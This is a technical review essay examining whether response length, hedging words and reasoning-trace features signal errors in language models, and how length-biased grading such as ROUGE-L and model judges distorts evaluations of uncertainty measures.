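Reasoning models may hedge a lot because their training taught them to write that way. Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, studied 15,282 responses from 15 open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, some trained to reason at length and some not. GPT-4o labeled each response for nine behaviors, including whether it expressed doubt or confusion. For each behavior they computed what they call lift:

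Lift = P(correct | behavior present) − P(correct | behavior absent)

Reasoning models expressed doubt in 25% to 85% of responses, depending on the benchmark, compared with 4% to 28% for the other models. The abstract puts the increase at three to seven times. Responses that expressed doubt were less often right, with a lift of −13.9 percentage points for text-only models and −16.1 for models that also take images.

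This could simply mean that models express doubt on harder questions. To check, Nyandwi and colleagues compared eight attempts at each of 250 problems from MATH-500. For text-only reasoning models, attempts with expressed doubt were 0.6 points more accurate than attempts without it, a difference indistinguishable from zero. For models without reasoning training, they were 9.4 points less accurate. So in reasoning models, expressed doubt seems to indicate a hard question more than a wrong attempt. In experiments by Yi and colleagues, however, trace length did separate right from wrong attempts at the same problem.

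The labels may understate how informative hedging is, because they record only whether doubt appears. A long trace that contains "maybe" once gets the same label as one that contains it fifty times. If nearly every attempt at a problem includes at least one "maybe", the label barely distinguishes between them.

Two other findings suggest that hedging is partly a matter of style. Nyandwi and colleagues examined an early version of Olmo 3 7B that had been trained only to imitate worked solutions, before the training that rewards correct answers. Already, 33.1% of its responses expressed doubt, compared with 1.0% for a version trained on ordinary instructions. Larger models expressed doubt less often. In one family of reasoning models, the rate fell from 66.7% at 2 billion parameters to 43.7% at 32 billion.

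Self-correction was more clearly linked to success. When a text-only reasoning model attempted the same question several times, the attempts in which it revised an earlier step were 26.7 points more accurate than the others. A "wait" that leads to a correction may therefore be a good sign, which supports the decision in *SELFDOUBT* to weigh checks against hedges.

In the strongest positive result, text-only models were right 99.6% of the time when GPT-4o judged that their expressed certainty matched the strength of their reasoning, and 20.0% of the time otherwise. This result needs more caution because GPT-4o could see the correct answer when judging. It could easily have labeled a response overconfident because the answer was wrong, and a user who does not know the answer could not apply the same test.

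### Does written doubt match internal doubt?

Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, compared the wording of each reasoning step with the model's internal confidence at that step. A language model rated how decisive the wording was, from 0 to 1. They estimated internal confidence in three ways: from token probabilities, from the network's internal activity combined with token probabilities, and from how often the model wrote something consistent with the original when they restarted the trace ten times before a step.

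Across steps, hedging had a rank correlation of 0.445 with the estimate from token probabilities, 0.210 with the one that uses internal activity, and 0.163 with consistency across restarts. The first correlation may be higher partly because forking tokens such as "maybe" tend to occur where the distribution is spread out, so a step full of them will score as less certain on a measure based on token probabilities. Consistency across restarts is closer to a measure of whether the model would reach the same conclusion again, and hedging was only weakly correlated with it.

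Gani and colleagues also compared two models before and after training on long worked solutions. The table shows their results on SuperGPQA, the set of graduate-level questions.

| Model | Median tokens | Decisiveness of wording | Confidence from internal activity | Confidence from token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before | 800 | 0.804 | 0.841 | 0.739 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, after | 7,300 | 0.463 | 0.888 | 0.787 |
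| Qwen2.5 7B, before | 800 | 0.959 | 0.911 | 0.909 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, after | 8,100 | 0.584 | 0.925 | 0.822 |

The traces became about nine or ten times as long and much less decisive, but internal confidence barely changed or even rose, except for Qwen2.5's confidence from token probabilities, which fell by 0.087, far less than its decisiveness did. For these models, the extra length and hedging came mainly from training on a new style of writing. Someone who compares a new model's hedge count or trace length with its predecessor's could therefore wrongly conclude that the new model is less sure.

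Subject matter affects hedging too. DeepSeek's 8-billion-parameter reasoning model answered 76.2% of legal questions correctly but only 6.3% of those in Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard expert test. Yet its wording was slightly less decisive on the legal questions (0.666 against 0.680).

Uncertainty measures that ignore wording can help predict correctness early in a trace. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) tracks how uncertainty estimates change as a model writes and uses the pattern to predict whether the answer will be right. The AUROC reached 0.807 on full traces and 0.801 on the first few hundred tokens. The early prediction cannot use total length directly, although the opening of a trace may help predict its length.

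Counting hedges doesn't help to find errors that a model states plainly. Kim and colleagues call a wrong answer a confabulation if it persists through every paraphrase they try and never comes with an expression of doubt. When the instructions asked only for an answer, confabulations accounted for 36% of the questions that the two models got wrong. Of the uncertainty-based detection methods that Kim and colleagues tested, those that relied on verbal signals were the worst at finding confabulations, and those that read the network's internal activity were the best.

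Inviting the models to write "I don't know" cut the share of confabulations to 4%, so many of these errors had shown no doubt only because the models weren't invited to express it. The uncertainty-based methods missed 50.4% of the remaining confabulations on average.

This seems to conflict with the finding in *SELFDOUBT* that reasoning without hedges is almost always right. The models and questions differ, but so does the amount of text. The absence of hedges is informative in a reasoning trace of several thousand tokens, where the model had many chances to write "maybe", but means almost nothing in a two-word answer, where it had hardly any.

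## Experiments that change length on purpose

Finished responses that differ in length always differ in other ways too. A 10,000-token trace usually answers a different question from a 1,000-token one, with different reasoning and a different spread of token probabilities, and any of these differences could explain a higher uncertainty score. Braun and colleagues point out that even comparing responses of similar length is still observational. It can't show what the score would have been if the same response had been longer.

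An experiment can show whether length itself affects a model's uncertainty if it changes the length and holds other things fixed. Researchers have changed length by inserting filler, banning or encouraging phrases, changing how they train a model, and forcing it to write more or less. Most of these methods change something else too. For example, 5,000 extra tokens of reasoning also add 5,000 steps of computation. It therefore matters whether an experiment changed the model's uncertainty, its accuracy, or only the measured value.

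### Padding a trace with numbers

The padding experiment by Braun and colleagues comes closest to changing length alone. They gave Gemma 4, an open Google model with 31 billion parameters, 24 short factual questions such as "What color is snow?" and recorded its answers with an empty reasoning trace. Then they repeated each question but filled the trace with a counting sequence ("1, 2, 3, 4..."), followed by the same answer. They tried 100 lengths, up to 20,000 tokens, and checked at each length that the model would still give the original answer if it always picked its most probable token.

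The answer and its correctness never changed, so a score that measures only doubt about the answer should have stayed about the same. What each score did instead depended on how it combines tokens:

| Score | How it combines tokens | Effect of more padding |
|---|---|---|
| Summed surprisal, TokUR | Adds a term for every token | Rises |
| Mean surprisal, predictive entropy, Self-Certainty, DeepConf | Averages over all tokens | Falls towards the filler's value |
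| Maximum softmax probability | Uses only the first token | Barely moves |
| Cone alignment | Reads the network's activity once, at the end of the trace | Moves a little, then levels off |

Self-Certainty and DeepConf average how concentrated the next-token distribution is. Cone alignment, part of the score that Braun and colleagues propose, measures how closely the network's internal state matches directions linked to words of doubt.

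The first two rows show sums growing and averages being diluted, as the formulas predict. In both cases, the score changed even though the answer stayed the same.

The model's uncertainty may still have shifted, because an answer whose probability fell from 0.99 to 0.60 would remain the most probable one and pass the check. In the published curves, each score is also rescaled within each question, so the curves show the direction of a change but not its size relative to the differences between questions.

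Padding probably exaggerates the effect of length in practice, because counting is about the most predictable text a model can produce, while long natural traces contain many forking tokens. Predictive entropy fell with padding but kept nearly all of its AUROC among natural responses of similar length. A score can also resist padding without being useful. Maximum softmax probability barely changed with padding, but its average AUROC on the paper's benchmarks was only 0.533.

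The experiment leaves out semantic entropy because measuring it requires sampling new answers, so the answer could not be kept fixed. On questions this easy, nearly all the samples would have had the same meaning anyway.

### Suppressing and injecting phrases

Ozaki, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning*, changed the wording of natural reasoning instead. They tested seven models on 21,500 multiple-choice questions. After each model's reasoning, they added "So, the answer is" and measured the probability of the option it chose, relative to the other options. They used regression to find words and phrases associated with higher or lower confidence. For a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, "options hmm" was associated with higher confidence and "really stuck" with lower confidence.

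One experiment tested whether such phrases affect confidence by rerunning the questions with new prompts. One prompt told the model to avoid the five phrases most strongly linked to high confidence, and another encouraged it to use them. Discouraging the phrases made the traces considerably shorter, and encouraging them also changed the distribution of lengths.

Ozaki and colleagues then sorted the responses into ten groups by length. Average confidence in each group was nearly the same with the original prompt, with suppression and with injection. Their estimates of how much confidence changed with length were close to zero for most models and had no consistent direction. They conclude that length does not explain the changes in confidence.

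This is some evidence against a direct effect of length on this kind of confidence, but it has two weaknesses. First, confidence had little room to vary, because the reported calibration errors and accuracies imply that six of the seven models had an average confidence of about 0.92 or more before any change to the prompt. Second, sorting the new responses by length brings back the problem with observational comparisons, since a 1,000-token response under suppression may answer a harder question than a 1,000-token response without it.

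The overlapping curves also count against the paper's main claim that the phrases affect confidence. If responses of equal length have the same confidence with and without the phrases, and length has no effect either, the phrases can have little effect on confidence. The main evidence for an effect is a fall in calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, but that gap can also shrink because accuracy rises. With the phrases suppressed, the calibration error of DeepSeek's 8-billion-parameter model fell from 0.198 to 0.166 while its accuracy rose from 0.759 to 0.826. If the model was overconfident throughout, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its calibration error, which rose from 0.957 to 0.992.

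Injection should have made calibration worse, but calibration error fell in five of the seven models. A control in which Ozaki and colleagues suppressed random phrases supports their view, because it raised the error in all seven. However, the control's reported accuracy loss for Qwen2.5 is 27.5, which can't be in percentage points because the model started at 27.4%. The figure is either a relative change or a mistake.

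Suppression clearly changed trace length, and it raised accuracy in five models and lowered it in two. Its effect on confidence is uncertain. The results don't show whether words such as "wait" lengthen a trace, because the researchers chose phrases for their link to confidence, and some of them, such as "final decision select", don't express doubt.

### Training without a reward for long wrong answers

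Wrong answers could also be longer because of a quirk in training. Many developers train reasoning models with a reinforcement-learning method called GRPO (group relative policy optimization). The model writes several responses to the same problem, and each response gets an advantage, A, which is positive if its reward is above the group's average and negative if it is below. Training then makes the tokens in responses with a positive advantage more likely and those in responses with a negative advantage less likely.

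GRPO divides each response's contribution by its number of tokens, so each token in a response with advantage A and length T gets a push of A/T. If a wrong response has an advantage of −1, each token gets −0.01 in a 100-token response and −0.001 in a 1,000-token one, so the penalty per token is weaker when a wrong answer is long. Right answers get a larger reward per token when they are short. This normalization alone could teach a model to write longer wrong answers, even if uncertainty plays no role.

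A variant called Dr. GRPO removes the division by length. Devic and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on competition mathematics with each method, then tested it on their ten datasets. They report response lengths for one of these, the trivia set TriviaQA.

| Result | Before training | GRPO | Dr. GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average AUROC of length | 0.558 | 0.585 | 0.591 |
| Average AUROC of verbalized confidence | 0.618 | 0.559 | 0.569 |
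| AUROC of length on TriviaQA | 0.538 | 0.643 | 0.683 |
| Mean characters on TriviaQA, right and wrong | | 795 and 2,846 | 1,003 and 1,314 |
| Median characters on TriviaQA, right and wrong | | 631 and 836 | 921 and 1,093 |

Length became a slightly better signal even without the incentive, so the incentive is probably not the only cause. Devic and colleagues also found that wrong answers were longer in Skywork-OR1, whose developers had removed the same division by length.

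These differences are small, however. Dr. GRPO leads GRPO by 0.006 on average, scoring higher on five datasets, lower on four and the same on one. Its gain over the original model is 0.033, and nearly half of that comes from TriviaQA. Neither version gets near the averages of about 0.7 that the larger reasoning models reached. The experiment is better evidence that the signal remains when the incentive is removed than that this kind of training creates a strong signal.

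The incentive does seem to affect how long the longest wrong answers get. After GRPO, wrong answers on TriviaQA were 3.6 times as long as right ones by the mean but only 1.3 times by the median, so a minority of very long responses accounts for most of the gap. After Dr. GRPO, the ratios were 1.3 and 1.2. AUROC depends only on the order of the lengths, so GRPO's much larger gap in means did not give it a higher score. Mean lengths can therefore be a poor guide to how well length separates right answers from wrong ones.

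With both methods, verbalized confidence became less informative about correctness, and the relation between length and correctness also changed. The experiment has no separate measure of the model's uncertainty, so it can't show whether the uncertainty itself changed.

### Forcing a model to keep reasoning

A reasoning model normally stops by writing a special marker. Researchers can block that marker, insert "Wait" and let the model continue. In *Does Thinking More always Help?*, Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) did this repeatedly with three small DeepSeek reasoning models, including the two that Yi and colleagues used.

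Accuracy first rose and then fell as traces got longer. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, the smallest model's accuracy was 82.2% with its natural traces, which averaged 385 tokens. It rose to 87.3% at 1,100 tokens and fell to 70.3% at 15,980. In a second version, the researchers kept inserting "Wait" until every trace had exactly the same length, which they varied from 256 to 16,384 tokens. Accuracy again declined as the required length grew.

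So extra length can cause errors. But this result does not show that length causes the errors in naturally long traces, which may be long because the problem is hard. Here the model was forced to continue to 15,980 tokens, about 40 times what it would have written on its own.

Ghosal and colleagues explain the rise and fall by the spread of the model's answers. In their simplified model, answers lie on a line. The model's answers form a bell curve with variance s², and the reward is another bell curve with variance r², whose peak is a distance d away. The expected reward is

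exp(−d² / (2(r² + s²))) / √(2π(r² + s²))

If d is larger than r, this is highest when r² + s² = d². Widening the spread up to that point helps because more answers land near the right one, but widening it further hurts because too many land far away. Accuracy could therefore rise for a while even if the reasoning got no better. This is only an analogy, since mathematics problems don't give credit for near misses. Extra reasoning may also correct real mistakes, and the accuracy curves are compatible with both explanations.

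To measure how much the answers varied, they sampled several final answers after each added "Wait". On GSM8K, the entropy of these answers rose from 0.23 to 2.79 as the average trace grew from 385 to 6,136 tokens. On MATH-500, it rose from 0.02 to 3.0, when accuracy was still 78.3%.

An entropy of 3.0 is hard to reconcile with that accuracy if it covers only different final answers. Even if the entropy is in bits, the remaining 21.7% of the probability would have to be spread over more than 1,000 different wrong answers. The paper's formula uses the probability of the output text, so the figure probably also includes variation in how the model words its final response, and it may grow with the length of that response. Uncertainty about the answer probably changed along with accuracy in this experiment, but the twelvefold rise in entropy likely overstates how much.

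### Reasoning before stating confidence

More reasoning can also make a confidence score more informative. In *Read Your Own Mind*, Podolak and Verma (2025) asked a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model 270 questions. They ended its reasoning at a set number of tokens, inserting "Wait" if it tried to stop earlier, and then asked for an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100%. For comparison, they computed semantic entropy from ten short answers written without reasoning, which together took about as many tokens as one reasoning trace of moderate length.

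| Questions | Method | Tokens | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact retrieval | Stated confidence, no reasoning | 16 | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| Fact retrieval | Stated confidence after reasoning | 223 | 0.53 | 0.84 |
| Fact retrieval | Semantic entropy | 177 | 0.47 | 0.89 |
| Mathematics | Stated confidence, no reasoning | 15 | 0.27 | 0.59 |
| Mathematics | Stated confidence after reasoning | 222 | 0.56 | 0.73 |
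| Mathematics | Semantic entropy | 241 | 0.25 | 0.86 |

Both accuracy and AUROC rose on the mathematics questions, so part of the AUROC gain may come from a change in which answers were wrong. Fact retrieval is a cleaner test because accuracy hardly changed. Stated confidence still became much better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Differences in trace length can't explain this, because the researchers set the length. The useful information must come from what the model wrote, or from the computation it did while writing.

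Across all the questions, the AUROC of stated confidence rose from 0.56 without reasoning to as much as 0.88 with it. Podolak and Verma think this happens because reasoning brings alternative answers into the text, and the stated confidence then summarizes them, much as semantic entropy summarizes several samples. They tested this by having GPT-4o mini predict the answer from the reasoning trace alone. With traces of about 3,400 tokens, the spread of its predictions had an AUROC of 0.841, almost the same as the 0.851 for the DeepSeek model's stated confidence.

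They also conclude that the model has no accessible internal sense of its uncertainty before it reasons, but this is too strong. Even without reasoning, the model's stated confidence did better than guessing on the factual questions. In other models, Kumaran and colleagues traced stated confidence to internal activity just after the answer, and probes have predicted correctness from the question alone.

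Better ranking does not guarantee better calibration, and some models become more overconfident as they reason. *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on statements for which experts had published confidence levels. On climate statements, the model's average confidence was 6 percentage points too high without reasoning and 21.3 points too high with a reasoning budget of 384 tokens. On statements from a second expert source, the overconfidence grew from 15.6 to 35.6 points with a budget of 320 tokens.

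*Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) found that calibration error also rose with more reasoning on questions that models got wrong at every level of reasoning. Because every answer in this group was wrong, the higher error means that the models stated more confidence in wrong answers. Moving from low to high reasoning raised calibration error by 7 percentage points for OpenAI's o3-mini and 2 points for Claude.

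One possible reason is that a longer argument makes even a wrong conclusion look better supported. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) proposes that extended reasoning makes a response more self-consistent, which leads the model to report higher confidence. Podolak and Verma, however, found that with extended reasoning, average confidence fell to about 80% for wrong answers and stayed near 95% for right ones. The models and tasks differ, so extra reasoning may expose alternatives in some settings and reinforce a first guess in others.

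The amount of reasoning can also affect whether a model answers at all. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) compared each model's responses to the same question with less and more reasoning. More reasoning reduced false answers in some models, including Grok-3 mini, and increased them in others. When only one response in a pair was false, the researchers checked whether the other was correct or had declined to answer. A drop in false answers may mean only that the model abstained more often.

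### Imposing brevity

Hakim (2026), in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, shortened responses instead. He first ran 31 models on 1,485 problems and picked out the 115 on which small models did better than large ones. He then tested three small and four large models on these problems under three conditions: a normal prompt, a word limit (50 words for mathematics and 10 for reading comprehension), and a request for the answer alone.

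With the word limit, the large models' median response shrank from 197 to 78 tokens and their accuracy rose from 40.2% to 66.5%. The small models' accuracy fell by 3.1 percentage points. Asking for the answer alone reduced accuracy in both groups, so some written reasoning helped.

Hakim attributes the gain to "overthinking", in which large models elaborate until they introduce mistakes. But the way he selected the problems makes the gain look larger than it would be in general. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of solving each problem, depending on small details of the prompt. If a researcher collects the problems it failed and tries a new prompt that is no better, accuracy on them still jumps from 0 to 70%. Hakim also chose the large models partly because they showed strong signs of overthinking, and he calls his estimate of how much brevity narrowed the gap between large and small models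 an upper bound.

Selection may not explain everything, since the small models had done unusually well on these problems yet lost little with the new prompt. A prompt that changed the wording without limiting the length would have tested this directly.

The benefit also depended on the task. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about a passage, the small models' lead grew slightly under the word limit, from 23.5 to 24.3 points. Hakim suggests that the extra text helps on these questions because they require combining information from several sentences.

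The experiment measured accuracy, not uncertainty, so it can't show whether shorter responses made the models more or less sure. But if most responses stay within a word limit, their lengths vary less and are less useful to a user for identifying which ones are wrong. Exceeding the limit may still be a sign of error, as it was in the tests by Zhang and colleagues, where models that had to answer in three words did worse when they wrote more.

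## How length-biased grading distorts tests of uncertainty measures

Graders sometimes label correct answers as wrong, which the experiments so far don't account for. If a grader tends to reject long answers, any uncertainty measure that rises with length will seem to detect errors, even though some of the rejected answers are correct. Santilli and colleagues call this a mutual bias, because length affects both the uncertainty score and the grader's mistakes.

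### A grader that rejects long answers

Suppose a model gives 50 short answers and 50 long ones, and half of each group are correct. Length is then unrelated to correctness, so its true AUROC as an uncertainty measure is 0.50. The grader marks 10 of the 25 correct long answers (40%) wrong and makes no other mistakes.

| | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|
| Right, labeled right | 25 | 15 |
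| Right, labeled wrong | 0 | 10 |
| Wrong, labeled wrong | 25 | 25 |

The grader has labeled 40 answers right and 60 wrong, which gives 2,400 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. In 875 of them (35 × 25), the answer labeled wrong is the longer one. In another 1,150, both answers are short or both are long, and each of these ties counts as half. The AUROC of length is therefore (875 + 575) / 2,400, or about 0.60.

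Suppose another measure has a true AUROC of 0.80 and does not depend on length. The same ten grading mistakes lower its AUROC to 0.75, and its advantage over length shrinks from 0.30 to 0.15. The AUROC of a score that treats short answers as uncertain would fall further, from 0.50 to 0.40. If the mistakes had fallen on five short and five long answers, the AUROC of length would have stayed at 0.50.

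### Why random mistakes keep the ranking

Santilli and colleagues start their proof from the pairs of answers that AUROC compares, one labeled right and one labeled wrong. Let A be the true AUROC of a measure, u the share of answers labeled right that really are right, and v the share of answers labeled wrong that really are wrong. Either label can be mistaken, so there are four kinds of pair. The last column assumes that the mistakes are unrelated to the uncertainty score.

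| What the pair really contains | Share of pairs | Chance that the answer labeled wrong has the higher score |
|---|---|---|
| A right and a wrong answer, correctly labeled | uv | A |
| Two right answers | u(1 − v) | ½ |
| Two wrong answers | (1 − u)v | ½ |
| A right and a wrong answer, with labels swapped | (1 − u)(1 − v) | 1 − A |

Multiplying each chance by its share and adding the results gives

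measured AUROC = ½ + (u + v − 1)(A − ½)

The factor u + v − 1 depends only on the grader, so every measure's score moves towards 0.5 by the same proportion. The ranking stays the same as long as the factor is positive, although chance can still reorder close results in a small sample. In the example, u is 1 and v is 50/60, so the factor is 5/6, which lowers a score of 0.80 to 0.75.

*Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* independently derives a simpler version. If half of the answers are right and a grader flips each label with probability p, a true AUROC of A is measured as A(1 − 2p) + p. The measured AUROC falls further when the model is accurate. If 90% of its answers are right and the grader flips 10% of the labels, half of the answers labeled wrong are actually right, and a true AUROC of 0.80 becomes 0.65.

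When the mistakes do depend on the score, the last column of the table no longer holds. In the example, all ten mislabeled answers are long, while 25 of the 40 answers labeled right are short. In pairs of two right answers, length therefore ranks the mislabeled one as more uncertain 81% of the time, counting ties as half, when it should do so 50% of the time. In effect, length scores higher for picking out the grader's mistakes. The size of this shift varies between measures, so it can change their order.

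Santilli and colleagues' inequality shows that such mistakes leave the measured AUROC higher than random mistakes would. The measured AUROC can still be below the true value, because grading mistakes generally lower it. Their conclusion that such mistakes overstate the true AUROC is therefore slightly too strong.

### How word overlap favors short answers

Many tests of uncertainty measures have used ROUGE-L, a score from research on summarization. It finds the longest sequence of words that the answer and the reference share in the same order. Precision divides the length of this sequence by the number of words in the answer, and recall divides it by the number of words in the reference. The usual version, F1, combines the two:

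F1 = 2 × shared words / (words in answer + words in reference)

In one example from *The Illusion of Progress*, a model was asked when *Pride and Prejudice* was written. It answered "Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813", and the reference was "1813". Only one of the answer's 12 words matches the reference, so its F1 is 2/13, or 0.15. Researchers often count an answer as right if it scores above 0.3 or 0.5, so this correct answer would be marked wrong under either threshold. In another example, the model answered "23 episodes" when the reference was "24 episodes". This wrong answer scores 0.5, which passes the 0.3 threshold.

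With a one-word reference and a threshold of 0.3, no answer longer than five words can pass. At 0.5, the limit is three words. Recall ignores answer length, but it lets a model pass by listing several candidate answers, as some models do in verbosity compensation.

Some graders are instead biased against short answers. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* found that common implementations of ROUGE-2 and BLEU, which match runs of words, return zero if the answer or the reference has fewer than two words for ROUGE-2 or four for BLEU. Most references in the paper's question sets have only one or two words, so BLEU can give zero to even a perfect one-word answer.

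### Seven graders compared

Santilli and colleagues tested how much the choice of grader matters. They ran four models from 2023 and 2024, each with about 7 billion parameters, on four sets of factual questions. The prompt asked for "a single brief but complete sentence". They scored the answers with eight uncertainty methods and graded them with seven kinds of grader. Some graders count shared words, some compare numerical representations of the texts' meaning, and two use a language model as the judge. The two judges are AlignScore, a small model trained to check whether texts agree, and the much larger Qwen2.5 72B, which gets the question, the reference and the answer in a prompt.

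To test which graders could be trusted, four people labeled each of 450 answers from Qwen2.5 7B. The two model judges agreed most closely with these labels, followed by ROUGE-L recall with the strictest threshold. ROUGE-L F1 depended heavily on the threshold and the length of the answer, and no single threshold suited all the datasets.

The ranking of the uncertainty methods changed with the grader. Santilli and colleagues included token and character counts as baselines. These counts were competitive under most graders based on word overlap or similarity of meaning but came last under the model judges. Sequence probability, perplexity and learned probes also changed position in the ranking.

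In the dispute over whether to divide surprisal by length, a grader that rejects long answers favors the sum over the mean. Santilli and colleagues suspect that this bias inflated the rank of sequence probability in an earlier benchmark. It could also have helped the sum in the tests by Aichberger and colleagues, who used a word-overlap score as well as a model judge. But *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, which shares three authors with the Aichberger paper, found that dividing by length hurt performance in nearly all its settings. These included programming and constrained writing tasks that software can check exactly, so biased grading probably isn't the only reason the sum did better.

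### Length under a model judge

*The Illusion of Progress* also found that ROUGE makes length look like a better measure of uncertainty than it is, but wrong answers were still longer when a model did the grading. The study tested Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on 3,610 questions from NQ-Open, 3,842 from TriviaQA and 4,150 from SQuAD. The models were asked to answer "as briefly as possible" and given either no examples or five examples of short answers. The study compared grading by ROUGE-L F1, at a threshold of 0.3, with grading by GPT-4o mini. The table gives AUROCs averaged over the three datasets.

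| Model and prompt | Length, ROUGE-L | Length, model judge | Semantic entropy, ROUGE-L | Semantic entropy, model judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, no examples | 0.790 | 0.643 | 0.751 | 0.760 |
| Llama, five examples | 0.692 | 0.671 | 0.742 | 0.773 |
| Mistral, no examples | 0.908 | 0.644 | 0.782 | 0.712 |
| Mistral, five examples | 0.865 | 0.693 | 0.750 | 0.732 |

Length beats semantic entropy in three of the four rows under ROUGE-L and in none under the judge. The largest drop from ROUGE-L to the judge is for Mistral without examples, where ROUGE-L was also least accurate. On NQ-Open, ROUGE-L marked 7.8% of Mistral's answers as correct, while the judge marked 39.0% as correct. Including examples made the answers more like the references, which reduced the distortion.

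In a further test, the researchers repeated the sentences in Mistral's answers. Under ROUGE-L, the AUROC on NQ-Open (apparently that of perplexity) rose from 0.852 to 0.964 after four repetitions. One likely reason is that repetition makes the labels depend even more on length. When written five times, a correct one-word answer still passes with a score of 0.33, but a correct three-word answer scores 0.125 and fails.

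With the judge's labels, length still has an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.69, well above guessing, yet it came last in the other study. Part of the difference is only in how the papers describe their results. A measure can rank last and still be informative, and *The Illusion of Progress* compared length with some weak methods. Its claim that length rivals complex detectors also relies partly on statistics over ten sampled answers, such as the spread of their lengths. This spread scored 0.751 for Llama with five examples, but only 0.610 for Mistral.

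The prompts probably matter more. When every answer has to be a complete sentence, much of the variation in length comes from the question's phrasing. When the model has to be as brief as possible, it can give just a name or date if it has one, and a long answer means it did not follow the instruction. Zhang and colleagues found that these long answers were more often wrong. The two studies also treated SQuAD differently. Santilli and colleagues supplied the passage containing the answer, whereas *The Illusion of Progress* made the models answer from memory.

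Refusals explain some of the rest, because *The Illusion of Progress* counted them as errors, and a refusal like "I don't have enough information to answer this question" is much longer than a correct answer like "Paris". Llama with five examples refused 692 questions on NQ-Open, about 27% of its errors there. If all these refusals were longer than every correct answer, length would have an AUROC of only 0.57 for the remaining errors, compared with the reported 0.69 for all errors. But on TriviaQA, Mistral with five examples refused 11 questions, about 1% of its errors, and length still had an AUROC of 0.729.

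Bias in GPT-4o mini could also contribute, but it would have to be severe. In the example with 100 answers, length's score rises from 0.50 to 0.69 only if the grader rejects two thirds of the correct long answers. The choice of models is a weaker explanation, since both studies included the same version of Mistral. Giving that model the same questions with both prompts, and counting refusals separately, would show how much each factor matters.

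Results from *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* fall between the two. The paper compared 14 methods and averaged the results over several model judges. Answer length ranked among the top three methods in 31% of the question-answering tests, compared with the 21% expected by chance. When the researchers picked the most favorable grader for each method, the figure for length rose to 56%.

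### Exact matching and its leaks

Althoubi avoids the problem by using questions whose answers a program can check. His grader compares a number with the correct number, or an option letter with the correct letter, and ignores the rest of the response. He argues that such a grader is not sensitive to length, so mutual bias cannot explain his high AUROCs for length.

This works as long as the program can find the answer. Althoubi's grader marked a response wrong if it could not match the response to an option, and unmatched responses tended to be long. The problem was largest for the Gemma models, which sometimes gave a computed value instead of a letter. For Gemma 3 12B, 5.0% of responses on MMLU-Pro and 7.0% on GPQA-Diamond had no match. On MMLU-Pro, the correlation between having no match and response length was 0.475.

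Unmatched responses can raise length's AUROC by only a limited amount. They made up about 16% of Gemma 3 12B's errors on MMLU-Pro. If length had an AUROC of 0.70 for the other errors, and every unmatched response were longer than every correct one, the overall AUROC would be 0.75. Fewer than 1% of responses from the Qwen3 and Olmo 3 models were unmatched. The open-ended mathematics problems have no options to match, but responses that reach the token limit before giving an answer have a similar effect.

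Exact matching is a much worse choice for free text, because "It launched in 1998" does not match "1998". *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (Feng, Zhang and Chen, 2026) had people check 141 answers to factual questions. Exact matching rejected 48 of the 115 correct answers and accepted none of the 26 wrong ones. Some of the 48 were paraphrases, and others were rejected because the list of references was incomplete or partly wrong.

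They also compared graders on a second set of answers from five older systems. People had labeled 384 of these answers right or wrong. The table shows the average credit each grader withheld from right answers and gave to wrong ones, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Grader | Withheld from right answers | Given to wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.821 | 0.010 |
| Word-overlap F1 | 0.666 | 0.069 |
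| Answer contains a reference | 0.284 | 0.058 |
| Model judge, right or wrong | 0.198 | 0.027 |
| Model judge, five-point scale | 0.161 | 0.071 |
| FactForm | 0.082 | 0.073 |

FactForm, their own method, accepts answers that match a reference and has a model check the others against evidence from Wikipedia. The ordinary judges have only the references, so they tend to reject correct answers that the references leave out. The human labels of Santilli and colleagues can't reveal this kind of mistake, because the annotators were told to compare each answer with the reference and ignore their own knowledge.

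Feng and colleagues do not report grading mistakes by length, but they show that the problem affects the Brier score as well as AUROC. The Brier score is the average squared difference between a stated confidence and the label (1 for right, 0 for wrong). Suppose one method gives a correct answer a confidence of 1.00 and another gives it 0.72. If the grader accepts the answer, their penalties are 0 and 0.08, so the more confident method scores better. If the grader rejects it, the penalties become 1 and 0.52, and the less confident method does.

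On 141 answers, the methods that scored best under exact matching beat the model's own stated confidence by 0.239, but under human labels they did worse than it by 0.103. On new questions, they did worse by only 0.017 under human labels, a difference that could be due to chance.

### Length bias in model judges

Model judges may have their own length bias. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) notes earlier findings that judges often prefer the longer of two responses. It measures the bias as the judge's accuracy when the better response is longer minus its accuracy when the better response is shorter. A judge that is right 80% of the time in the first case and 60% in the second would have a length bias of 20 percentage points.

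The bias may not carry over from choosing between two responses to checking one against a reference, because the tasks are different. If it does, it could make length look less useful than it is, which is the opposite of ROUGE's effect. In the example with 100 answers, a judge that accepted 40% of the wrong long answers would lower the AUROC of length from 0.50 to 0.40. Santilli and colleagues saw no sign of this bias in their judges' scores, but all their answers were brief.

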